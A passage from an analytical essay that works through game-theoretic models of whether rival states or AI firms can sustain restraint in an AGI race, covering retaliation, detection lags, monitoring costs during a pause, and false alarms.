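A rising chance would be a serious problem. If both countries expect that from some year onwards AGI will be so close that they will race regardless of past behaviour, restraint unravels back to the present, as in a game with a known last round. Restraint could survive if both expected AGI to be so dangerous by then that neither would want to race alone.

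RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches a similar conclusion. As rivals come to believe that AGI is near, the time left to punish a defector shrinks, and so does the value of catching one. Fear partly deters a state that expects to suffer from a disaster it might cause, but according to the paper, that fear doesn't stop defections aimed purely at reaching AGI first.

### Retaliation in short and long races

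In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied tit-for-tat in a race with a finish line. In their model, the first developer to complete a number of development steps wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. Each round also brings a small benefit. A developer that follows safety precautions pays a small cost and completes one step per round. A developer that ignores them completes s steps per round (s > 1), but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is p_r for a developer that always ignores precautions, and proportionately lower for one that ignores them only some of the time.

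The researchers modelled a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever does better. Each developer uses one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe (tit-for-tat). The researchers then calculated how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

The results depend on how far away the finish is. A prize of 10,000 that is 100 steps away is worth 100 a step, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4 a round. If cutting corners then makes developers 1.5 times as fast and the disaster risk is 60 percent, always-unsafe developers take over. Retaliation comes too late to stop them. A conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind in the first round and then only matches its rival's speed, so it never catches up and the rival takes the whole prize. Cutting corners in response also doesn't slow the rival down. Adding the conditional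 strategy to a population of always-safe and always-unsafe developers therefore made no difference to whether safety won.

With a million steps, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per step, so the steady income along the way matters most. At the same 60 percent risk, the safe and conditionally safe strategies now drive out the unsafe one. Reciprocity is most useful here when unsafe conduct is rarely detected. The researchers gave unsafe developers a chance of being caught in each round and losing that round's income. When this chance was low, the conditional strategy withstood unsafe developers over a wider range of disaster risks than unconditional safety did. When it was high, unconditional safety did better, because a developer that retaliates by cutting corners can also be caught.

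For a short race, the payoffs are simple enough to write down. Let k = s(1 − p_r), the speed of an unsafe developer multiplied by its chance of keeping what it wins. Counted in prizes and adjusted for how quickly they come, the payoffs are T = k, R = ½, P = k/2 and S = 0. Everyone is better off if everyone is safe when k is below 1, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

But a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival averages ¼ by being safe and ¾k by being unsafe. Imitation therefore favours safety only when k is below ⅓, or

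p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all prefer a safe race but end up in an unsafe one. They argue that below 33 percent, making everyone comply with safety rules would reduce welfare, because the gain in speed outweighs the risk.

Stafford and Trager object that this approach replaces strategic choice with natural selection. In the model, unsafe developers flourish or die out in a population, whereas they argue that states choose and that one state's failure harms the others. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when setbacks also hit the other participants, which answers the point about harm. The point about choice is stronger, because two governments are not a population of 100 imitators. It doesn't change the outcome at risks of 33 to 67 percent, where the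 short race is a prisoner's dilemma and governments that chose strategically would cut corners too. But between 67 and 78 percent, R is larger than T and the game is a stag hunt, so two governments that trusted each other could both be safe, although a population of imitators would not be.

### When racing endangers both sides

If racing brings disaster closer, each side has a reason to hold back that does not depend on retaliation. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when this reason is strong enough. The paper models the players as profit-maximising firms, but suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

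Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the highest AI capability that safety research and institutions can cope with at the time, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster can strike at any time, and the probability per unit of time (the hazard) stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains exposed until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

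Until then, a firm with capability K₁ whose rival has capability K₂ earns a profit flow of

e^(αK₁ − βK₂), where α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. If both advance together, both firms' profits grow at the rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at the rate r, which the economists assume is greater than α − β.

Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. They can both advance at speed g and never face any danger, or both race. Per unit of current profit, these paths are worth

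V_pace = 1/(r − g(α − β))

V_race = 1/(r − (α − β) + h).

The effective hazard h is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both firms get when both race instead of pacing.

A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, determines whether racing can last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more than it would if both slowed, because the rival's progress continues to eat into its profits. It needs a greater danger to make that worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem uses the two cutoffs to divide races into three regions:

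- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing forever.
- If h lies between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

In this theorem's equilibria, each firm considers only the current positions, not how they came about. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. When firms are level at the threshold, they pace. No firm punishes another for past conduct, but a firm that pulls ahead knows its rival will race to catch up.

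In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9. The table also includes a lower and a higher hazard for comparison.

| Effective hazard | V_pace | V_race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

If one unit of time is 20 years, the discount rate is 15 percent a year, the cutoffs are hazards of 2.5 and 5 percent a year, and the effective hazard in the example is 4.5 percent a year. Even with a hazard that high, two firms that care only about profit might race.

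Suppose a leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and a follower is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then starts pacing too, slowing is worth 0.370 per unit of the leader's initial profit. But if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again, slowing is worth only 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 from racing from the beginning. The leader therefore prefers to race against a rival that always races, because slowing gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

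But the loss from slowing alone is only about 1.5 percent. A leader unsure of its rival would slow down if it saw more than about a 17 percent chance that the follower would stop racing after catching up. So the obstacle in the middle region is mistrust, as in a stag hunt, and in this example relatively little trust is enough to overcome it.

Fudenberg and Koh then add retaliation. From a tie at the threshold, grim trigger sustains permanent pacing if and only if V_pace is at least V_race for both firms at every capability level from there on. The result requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, because otherwise a firm might not want to carry out the threat. A constant hazard of 0.9 would meet this requirement, but the example just given does not, because its hazard keeps rising with the distance above safety.

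With the profit function above, this is the same condition as the lower cutoff, so the threat of endless racing doesn't make permanent pacing possible at any level of danger where it was impossible before. The condition has no counterpart to T, which a defector in the repeated game gets for a full round before the rival reacts. Here the rival sees the change and can match it at once, so the defector gains no lead. The condition therefore requires only that mutual pacing be at least as good as mutual racing, or R ≥ P.

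When the danger is low and firms are impatient enough, no strategy based on past behaviour can sustain restraint. The economists show that if h is below the lower cutoff and r + h is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie at the threshold has both firms racing for ever. In the example the right-hand side is 5. With a constant hazard of 0.3, the discount rate would have to exceed 4.7, well above the 3 they assume, so the result covers only very impatient firms. It holds because each firm can guarantee itself V_race by racing, whatever its rival does. Any agreement would therefore have to give the two firms at least twice that much in total, and under these conditions only racing does.

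Patience plays a different role here than in the repeated game. If the hazard is the same at every distance above safety, neither cutoff depends on r. If the hazard rises with distance, more patient firms are more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the dangers that come late in a race. Faster safety progress also helps, because firms lose less growth by waiting for it. But if the hazard rises steadily from zero, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

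This conclusion about safety progress does not hold in every model. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states respond by deploying versions they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. These states compete for a decisive advantage, so safety improvements make a gamble on winning more attractive, whereas the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have no final prize to gamble on.

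Firms may also prefer to race on when capability is already far above the safety threshold, because waiting would mean a long period of lost growth during which the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or two and a half years on the scale used above. An agreement to pace would therefore be easier to reach before capability is far above the threshold. The model also assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is, which nobody does for real AI systems. On the other hand, the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and the economists note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about the harm to society.

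An earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin*, shows that fear of disaster can restrain firms even without a threat to resume racing. In the model, a firm that stops can never restart, so it cannot punish a rival that continues. But if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival were not racing. The first firm to stop knows that the other will then have no reason to keep racing alone.

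### Why the models disagree

Root is much less optimistic about repetition. Repeating the RAND paper's game of mutual sabotage makes the competition worse. So do the option of striking first and "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might provide. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when Root adds to the game dangers that accumulate and threaten everybody, such as misuse or the spread of the technology.

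The folk theorem allows permanent sabotage as well as restraint. Repetition could even do harm if sabotage in one round left the victim less able to retaliate in the next. Each side would then have more to gain by striking early, as in the example of a decisive lead. Danger also carries over between rounds in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where its accumulation can make mutual safety the better course over the whole game, even though the unsafe move has the higher payoff in every round.

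Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest even without repeated play. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1, but if either state loses control of its AI, both lose C. The outcome depends on C, how much the winner gains over the loser, the gap in capability between the states, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

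For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds for how bad losing control is relative to how good a safe win is: about 1.6 and 8.9. Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above the second, a state would pause even if its rival raced. If the loser of a race that ends safely keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

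A gap in capability makes the leader more willing to pause than the follower. Suppose a winner-takes-all race has the same low uncertainty, and the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. The leader would join a pause once C exceeded about 0.04, but the follower would join only once C exceeded about 3.1. A moratorium therefore depends on persuading the state that is behind, which has more to gain from a gamble.

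Roussel and colleagues believe that states increasingly see the danger as large. They cite open letters by researchers, polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes governments have founded since. But a government can sign a declaration and found an institute without giving up much, and still rank victory above safety. These examples are therefore better evidence of public concern than of the value of C that a government would act on.

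The models differ on whether the race can be won. Roussel and colleagues end the race when one state develops superintelligence, and Abraham and colleagues end it with AGI, so in both models nobody can retaliate after the final contest. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lead makes a firm richer but never ends the competition. The gap also never widens by itself, so a follower can always catch up with a leader that slows down. If automated research made a small lead grow, as in the IAPS argument, a rival's threat to race in response would no longer deter the leader, and the grim-trigger result would no longer apply.

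The two models also place the danger at different times. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it is present whenever capability exceeds safety, so each period of restraint reduces risk immediately. In the RAND prisoner's dilemma, the added harm comes only when AGI arrives. A country that holds back for years and then races at the end still suffers all of it, so the agreement is hardest to keep in the last stretch before AGI.

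What happens to the loser matters for both reasons. A state that expects to recover from second place can try restraint and respond later if its rival defects, but one that expects to be subjugated cannot risk waiting to find out what its rival is doing. The follower in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* avoids this problem partly because it observes its rival's progress immediately. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a lasting lead before its rival knew there was anything to respond to.

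## How quickly must cheating be discovered?

The grim-trigger calculations so far assume that each side learns the other's move at the end of every round, but a secret training run could go unnoticed for much longer. The detection lag is the time between a defection and its discovery. During the lag, the cheater gets T in every round and its rival gets S.

### A lag in the repeated game

Suppose a country responds to a defection k rounds after it began, and then races for ever. The punishment will come whatever the cheater does in the meantime, so the cheater does best to race in all k rounds. It gets T in each of them and P afterwards. Restraint pays if

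R ≥ (1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏP,

which gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When k = 1, this is the ordinary grim-trigger condition. With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 0.32. At δ = 0.9, δᵏ is 0.35 for ten rounds and 0.31 for eleven, so cheating must be discovered within ten rounds. Cheating for ten rounds yields 24.3, less than the 25 from restraint, but cheating for eleven yields 25.1. If players are less patient, discovery must come sooner, within three rounds at δ = 0.7 and within one at δ = 0.5.

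The k rounds include the time it takes to respond to cheating as well as the time it takes to detect it. A government that learns of a hidden data centre must still decide whether the evidence is good enough and restart its own programme, and the cheater stays ahead in the meantime.

Late discovery also makes short punishments useless. At δ = 0.9, one round of racing was enough to deter a defection that the rival saw immediately. If the rival responds after five rounds, the punishment must last at least four rounds, and if it responds after ten, at least twenty. Both countries get 1.0 instead of 2.5 in each punishment round, so slow detection also increases the innocent country's losses.

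The cheater may not know when it will be found out. If each round of cheating has the same chance of being discovered, the threat deters cheating at δ = 0.9 when that chance is at least 5.2 percent. At 5.2 percent, cheating would last 19 rounds on average, almost twice the longest fixed lag at which the threat still works. Discovery at a random time deters better than a fixed lag of the same average length because the cheater cares more about the risk of being caught early than about the chance of going undetected for a very long time.

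In theory, players can sustain restraint even if they discover cheating late. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to players who see each other's moves after a fixed, finite delay. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends it to delays of random length. Its players wait before responding to a move so that everyone who needs to act on it has time to learn of it. But waiting barely reduces their payoffs only if they are very patient. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) cites work finding that mutual cooperation rose as reaction delays fell in a prisoner's dilemma where players could switch moves at any moment.

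Governments are probably patient enough to sustain restraint. If a government discounts the future at 15 percent a year and is sure the game will continue, the condition allows a detection lag of about eight years. Nobody would accept a lag that long in an AI treaty. The figure is so high because the cheater in this game keeps no advantage once the punishment starts, so both sides then race as equals.

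Suppose instead that each round of undetected racing has a chance z of producing a decisive lead, which gives the cheater T for ever. The chance that it still has no such lead after k rounds is (1 − z)ᵏ, and the condition becomes

[δ(1 − z)]ᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The table gives the longest lag, in rounds, at which restraint still pays.

| Chance of a decisive lead per round (z) | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
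|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 113 |
| 5% | 7 | 18 |
| 10% | 5 | 9 |
| 25% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

If a lead cannot become decisive, greater patience raises the longest permissible delay in detecting cheating from 10 rounds to 113. If a lead has a 25 percent chance of becoming decisive each round, the same increase in patience adds only one round. Detection must therefore be fast mainly because the cheater may win before anyone notices, and much less because governments are impatient.

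### Progress hidden until deployment

A laboratory can pull ahead secretly by not releasing its best model. Fudenberg and Koh add this possibility to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by having a firm develop a model internally and deploy it after a fixed time L. The model earns profits, adds to the danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one starts to race. The other takes L units of time to find out and keeps pacing until then, so the cheater builds a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is again the pacing speed. The rival then races too. The lead stops growing but never closes, and the cheater earns higher profits from it until disaster strikes.

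Whether this is worth doing depends on the danger. The paper's fourth proposition uses the same effective hazard h and the same two cutoffs as the model without a lag:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing, however short the lag.
- If h is at or above that cutoff and the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, the firms can keep pacing if and only if L is no longer than a maximum, L*.
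- If h is at or above (1 − g)α, they can keep pacing at any lag.

In the middle case, a firm paces as long as it has always paced and everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and otherwise it races. In the high-danger case no threat is needed, because a firm would rather pace beside a pacing rival even if the rival never found out that it had raced. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every detection lag, so fast detection makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. The three cases cover every possibility only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises as capability moves further above safety, h can be below the upper cutoff while the highest hazard is above it, and the proposition doesn't settle what happens then.

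With a constant hazard, the maximum lag follows from V_pace and V_race, the values of mutual pacing and mutual racing given earlier, and from the value of racing against a rival that never finds out:

V_secret = 1/(r + h − α + βg).

Write a for the denominator of V_secret. A firm that cheats gets V_secret − e^(−aL)(V_secret − V_race), so pacing is sustainable if

e^(−aL) ≥ (V_secret − V_pace)/(V_secret − V_race).

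This is the lagged trigger condition with V_secret in place of T, V_pace in place of R, V_race in place of P, and e^(−aL) in place of δᵏ.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, as before, and a hazard of 0.8, a is 2.3, V_secret is 0.435, V_pace is 0.400 and V_race is 0.357. The right-hand side is then 0.448, so L* = −ln(0.448)/2.3, or about 0.35 units of time. As a check, cheating is worth 0.396 at a lag of 0.3 and 0.404 at a lag of 0.4, so it matches the 0.400 from pacing somewhere between those lags.

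| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

These figures are not forecasts in months or years. On the earlier scale of 20 years per unit of time, a lag of 0.35 is seven years. If the unit is ten years, the lag is three and a half years, but the discount rate doubles to 30 percent a year and the hazard to 8 percent. Nobody has measured α, β or g for real laboratories. The pattern is more informative than the numbers. When the hazard rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the permissible lag grows sevenfold, so firms that fear a race more can tolerate slower detection of cheating.

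Firms can change the lag before cheating is discovered more easily than they can change how dangerous they think a race is. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a firm could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by hosting an evaluator from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Rivals could then respond sooner if the firm cheated, which would make the firm's promise to pace more credible and the rivals' promises easier to keep.

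### Finding out that a rival has stopped

Firms may also need to detect restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart development once they stop, and each firm needs to learn whether its rival has stopped. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

A firm that advances for a moment longer raises all its future profits by a small proportion but risks losing them all in a disaster. The stopping threshold is the first point at which the hazard is at least as high as the proportional gain in profit from advancing while a rival at the same level stands still. With the profit function above, a firm reaches this threshold when the hazard rises to α. Neither firm goes past it if each sees the other stop immediately.

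Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has stopped or is still developing. If one firm stops first, its rival pulls ahead and the danger continues until the rival learns of the stop. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which both firms are already past the threshold, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and a constant hazard of 1. Per unit of current profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop together and 1.18 if both race for ever, while a firm that stops when its rival never does gets 0.74. Racing for ever is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. If news is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they may hold out for a while because each would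 prefer the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the average delay is short, the expected overshoot of the threshold is at most roughly proportional to it.

That result requires each firm to be sure that its rival is rational. In the last part of the paper, each firm thinks there is some chance that the other is of a type that will never stop, whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational, and it falls into three zones:

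- With low trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, there are two equilibria. In one, rational firms all stop immediately, and in the other nobody ever stops.
- With high trust, a rational firm would rather stop first than race for ever beside a rival that is holding out, so permanent racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely.

In the example, if news takes an average of two units of time to arrive, medium trust begins at about 9 percent and high trust at about 17 percent. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. When trust is 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 percent.

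At a trust of about 8 percent, faster news at first does harm. When the average delay is longer than 2.3 units of time, rational firms can both stop immediately. When it is between 2.3 and 0.56 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When it is shorter than 0.56 units, stopping becomes possible again.

Instead of stopping at the agreed moment, a firm can keep developing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. It loses a little from the extra danger if the rival is rational, but avoids being left behind if the rival never stops. When news is slow, waiting for confirmation means a long and dangerous delay. Faster news shortens the delay and makes waiting attractive, so the agreement to stop at the same time breaks down. With very fast news, early stopping returns, but one firm leads and the other follows. The leader can risk stopping first because a rational rival will learn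 of it and stop almost at once.

In this example, the reversal affects only firms whose trust lies between about 7 and 12 percent. It could occur between deeply suspicious rivals, but it is hardly a general argument against transparency. It also depends on stopping being permanent. A state that pauses can normally restart, so it loses less if its rival turns out to be cheating. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so could support stopping even before the threshold, but could also sustain races beyond it.

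### The response window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much monitoring a pause needs and whether the two sides would pay for it. The response window, w, is the time within which a country can still respond effectively to a defection it has discovered. In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead, and both countries agree to stop improving their most capable AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must find out and restart before the follower overtakes it.

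The leader proposes a monitoring level m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. The monitoring would detect a secret advance m times a month on average. If it detects one within the window, the other country restarts and both get P. Otherwise, the cheater gets T and the other country gets S.

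The calculations here use Gan's payoffs, which come from assumptions about what each country wants. Survival is worth 1, and full control over the technology is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out alone and takes all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint therefore yields 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 for each country, and a successful breakout yields 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for the country that breaks out.

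The threat to restart is credible because P exceeds S. Restarting restores the innocent country's half share of control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. This gain outweighs the 0.6 increase in its development costs and the 0.2 it loses through the added risk to its survival.

A cheater escapes discovery throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). Restraint pays if

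R ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))P,

which gives

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w.

With the numbers used so far, the logarithm is 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so m must be at least 0.032 findings a month. At that minimum rate, a secret advance would go undiscovered for 31 months on average, but the 32 percent chance of discovery within the window is enough to deter cheating.

The 32 percent equals the grim-trigger threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). In both cases a cheater faces a mixture of T and P, and cheating is deterred if that mixture is worth no more than R. Under grim trigger, the cheater gets T first and P later, and the weight on P is δ, or δᵏ with a lag. In Gan's game, the cheater gets either T or P, and the weight on P is the probability of being caught in time. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the smallest weight on P that deters cheating is also the same.

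Countries will also accept monitoring only if it lowers their payoffs by no more than the agreement raises them. In Gan's example, monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Mutual restraint raises that payoff by R − P, or 1.5, so each country will accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. An agreement is possible only if this is enough to deter cheating. The monitoring needed for deterrence equals this maximum when the window is 6.89 months and exceeds it when the window is shorter. A country that sees little danger in racing is harder to include because it gains less from restraint and takes more monitoring to deter. With P at 2.2 instead of 1.0, the required chance of discovery rises to 70 percent, and the monitoring needed at the start would be nine times what the countries were willing to accept.

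With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even with the most monitoring the countries would pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 percent chance of success. An agreement of this kind protects a country from a rival that calculates as the model assumes, but much less from one that misjudges the odds or values control of the technology more than the country thinks.

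### Why time runs out during a pause

The response window shrinks over the course of the pause even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that they keep adding chips throughout, so computing capacity doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating late has far more computing power to close it with.

At the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it is only six months behind. Most of its progress, 81 percent at first, comes from learning what the leader already knows, a process Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. The follower must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, which is where the extra chips help.

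| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of restraint after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months, and at least one country would no longer agree to continue restraint. By month 24, restraint is worth less than the 1.0 each country would get from an open race. The gap in capability does not change during this time, so an inspector who watched only that gap would miss the problem.

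A fixed standard for detection therefore fails partway through the pause. A rule that inspectors must uncover cheating within a year would suit the start. If the follower began to cheat in month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found out. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time or an earlier scheduled restart. In the model, only growth in the follower's computing capacity shortens the catch-up time, so freezing that capacity would keep the catch-up time constant. A pause on training that leaves both sides free to build data centres is much less stable than one that also stops their construction.

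The date of 18.9 months is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
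| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |

Shared safety research makes restraint more valuable. In Gan's simulation, a follower that does as much safety research as the leader cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the game's 10 percent risk, which raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. The temptation to cheat falls, the countries will pay more for monitoring, and discovering cheating within 5.44 months is enough. These benefits last as long as verifying the safety research adds no more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

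With monitoring at half the cost, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months, because after that the scheduled restart would arrive before a cheater could catch up. Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Those five years are more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in the main example, so the plan would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or some other safeguard.

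### Closer rivals have less time

A follower still six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The countries wouldn't pay for that much at the original price, but they would at half the price, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

If the follower could learn nothing from the leader, an agreement could start only when the leader was at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal computing power, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter as much. For a follower with a fifth, roughly China's position relative to the United States, Gan's formula gives 4.3 months. The Mozilla estimate cited at the beginning put the best open-weight models 4.4 months behind the American leaders. This suggests that the real rivals are close enough for the cost of monitoring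 to matter a great deal. It doesn't show that an agreement is just feasible, because the payoffs are invented and Chinese laboratories do learn from American ones, which shortens the time further.

When countries have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Restraint then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of progress at full speed is enough, no affordable monitoring deters cheating. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of such progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

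The leader may cheat too, and Gan's main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement again ends at month 12.4. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control in an open race, the agreement would last only until month 10.8, because the follower would have less to gain from restraint and more to gain from cheating.

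These dates all assume that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat for the leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, after its scheduled restart. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's programme. If only the final result mattered, the leader could safely discover this kind of cheating much later.

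Greater danger doesn't necessarily make the agreement easier to keep. The simulation behind the catch-up times uses far higher risks than the game, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start and 2.3 percent if they complete the 36-month pause. When Gan puts these risks into the game, the leader at first prefers to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, because restarting is too dangerous. During that time, no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement is possible from then until month 10.4. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* doesn't have this problem at high hazards, because a firm would then pace without any threat, whereas in Gan's game the follower's desire for control still tempts it to cheat.

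The game also covers only one review block, meaning the decisions at a single review date with fixed payoffs. The countries don't renegotiate or build a reputation, and a country that starts cheating can't stop. Gan thinks repeated renewals could make restraint easier, because each side would have future agreements to lose. But the model also leaves out discounting within a block. A country that cared less about late punishment would need closer monitoring, so the agreement would end sooner.

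Finally, inspectors in Gan's game never mistake innocent activity for cheating. Searching harder uncovers cheating sooner, but in practice it also turns up more activity that only looks like cheating. A government that restarts its programme in response ends a bargain that nobody had broken.

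## What happens when the signs of cheating are unreliable?

Evidence of cheating can be wrong as well as late. Suppose that during a pause on large training runs, a Chinese laboratory releases a model far better than American analysts expected. The laboratory may have trained the model in secret, or its researchers may have found a better algorithm, which the agreement allowed. From outside, the two can look the same. If the algorithm explains the improvement, the release is a false alarm, meaning a signal of cheating when nobody has cheated.

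In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson examine how uncertainty in arms races arises from deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, and problems of interpretation and control. All of these could affect an AI agreement. A laboratory might even break the rules against its own government's wishes, and the rival government would then have to guess which of them had decided to cheat.

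Even a fairly good alarm gives mostly false warnings when cheating is rare. Suppose an alarm sounds in 50 percent of the rounds in which a country cheats and in 5 percent of those in which it doesn't. If the country cheats in 2 percent of rounds, there is only a 17 percent chance that the country has cheated when the alarm sounds.

### How tit-for-tat turns one mistake into many

Tit-for-tat works badly when there are false alarms. In the table below, both countries follow tit-for-tat, and the United States wrongly concludes in the first round that China has raced.

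| Round | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back, but thinks China is racing | Holds back |
| 2 | Races | Holds back |
| 3 | Holds back | Races |
| 4 | Races | Holds back |

They keep taking turns racing, as they would after a real defection, and each averages about 1.9 a round instead of 2.5. A second mistake could restore restraint, but it could also leave both racing at once. If each country is as likely to mistake restraint for racing as racing for restraint, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes in the long run and average 1.83. This long-run average is the same however rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes start fewer cycles of retaliation but also end fewer.

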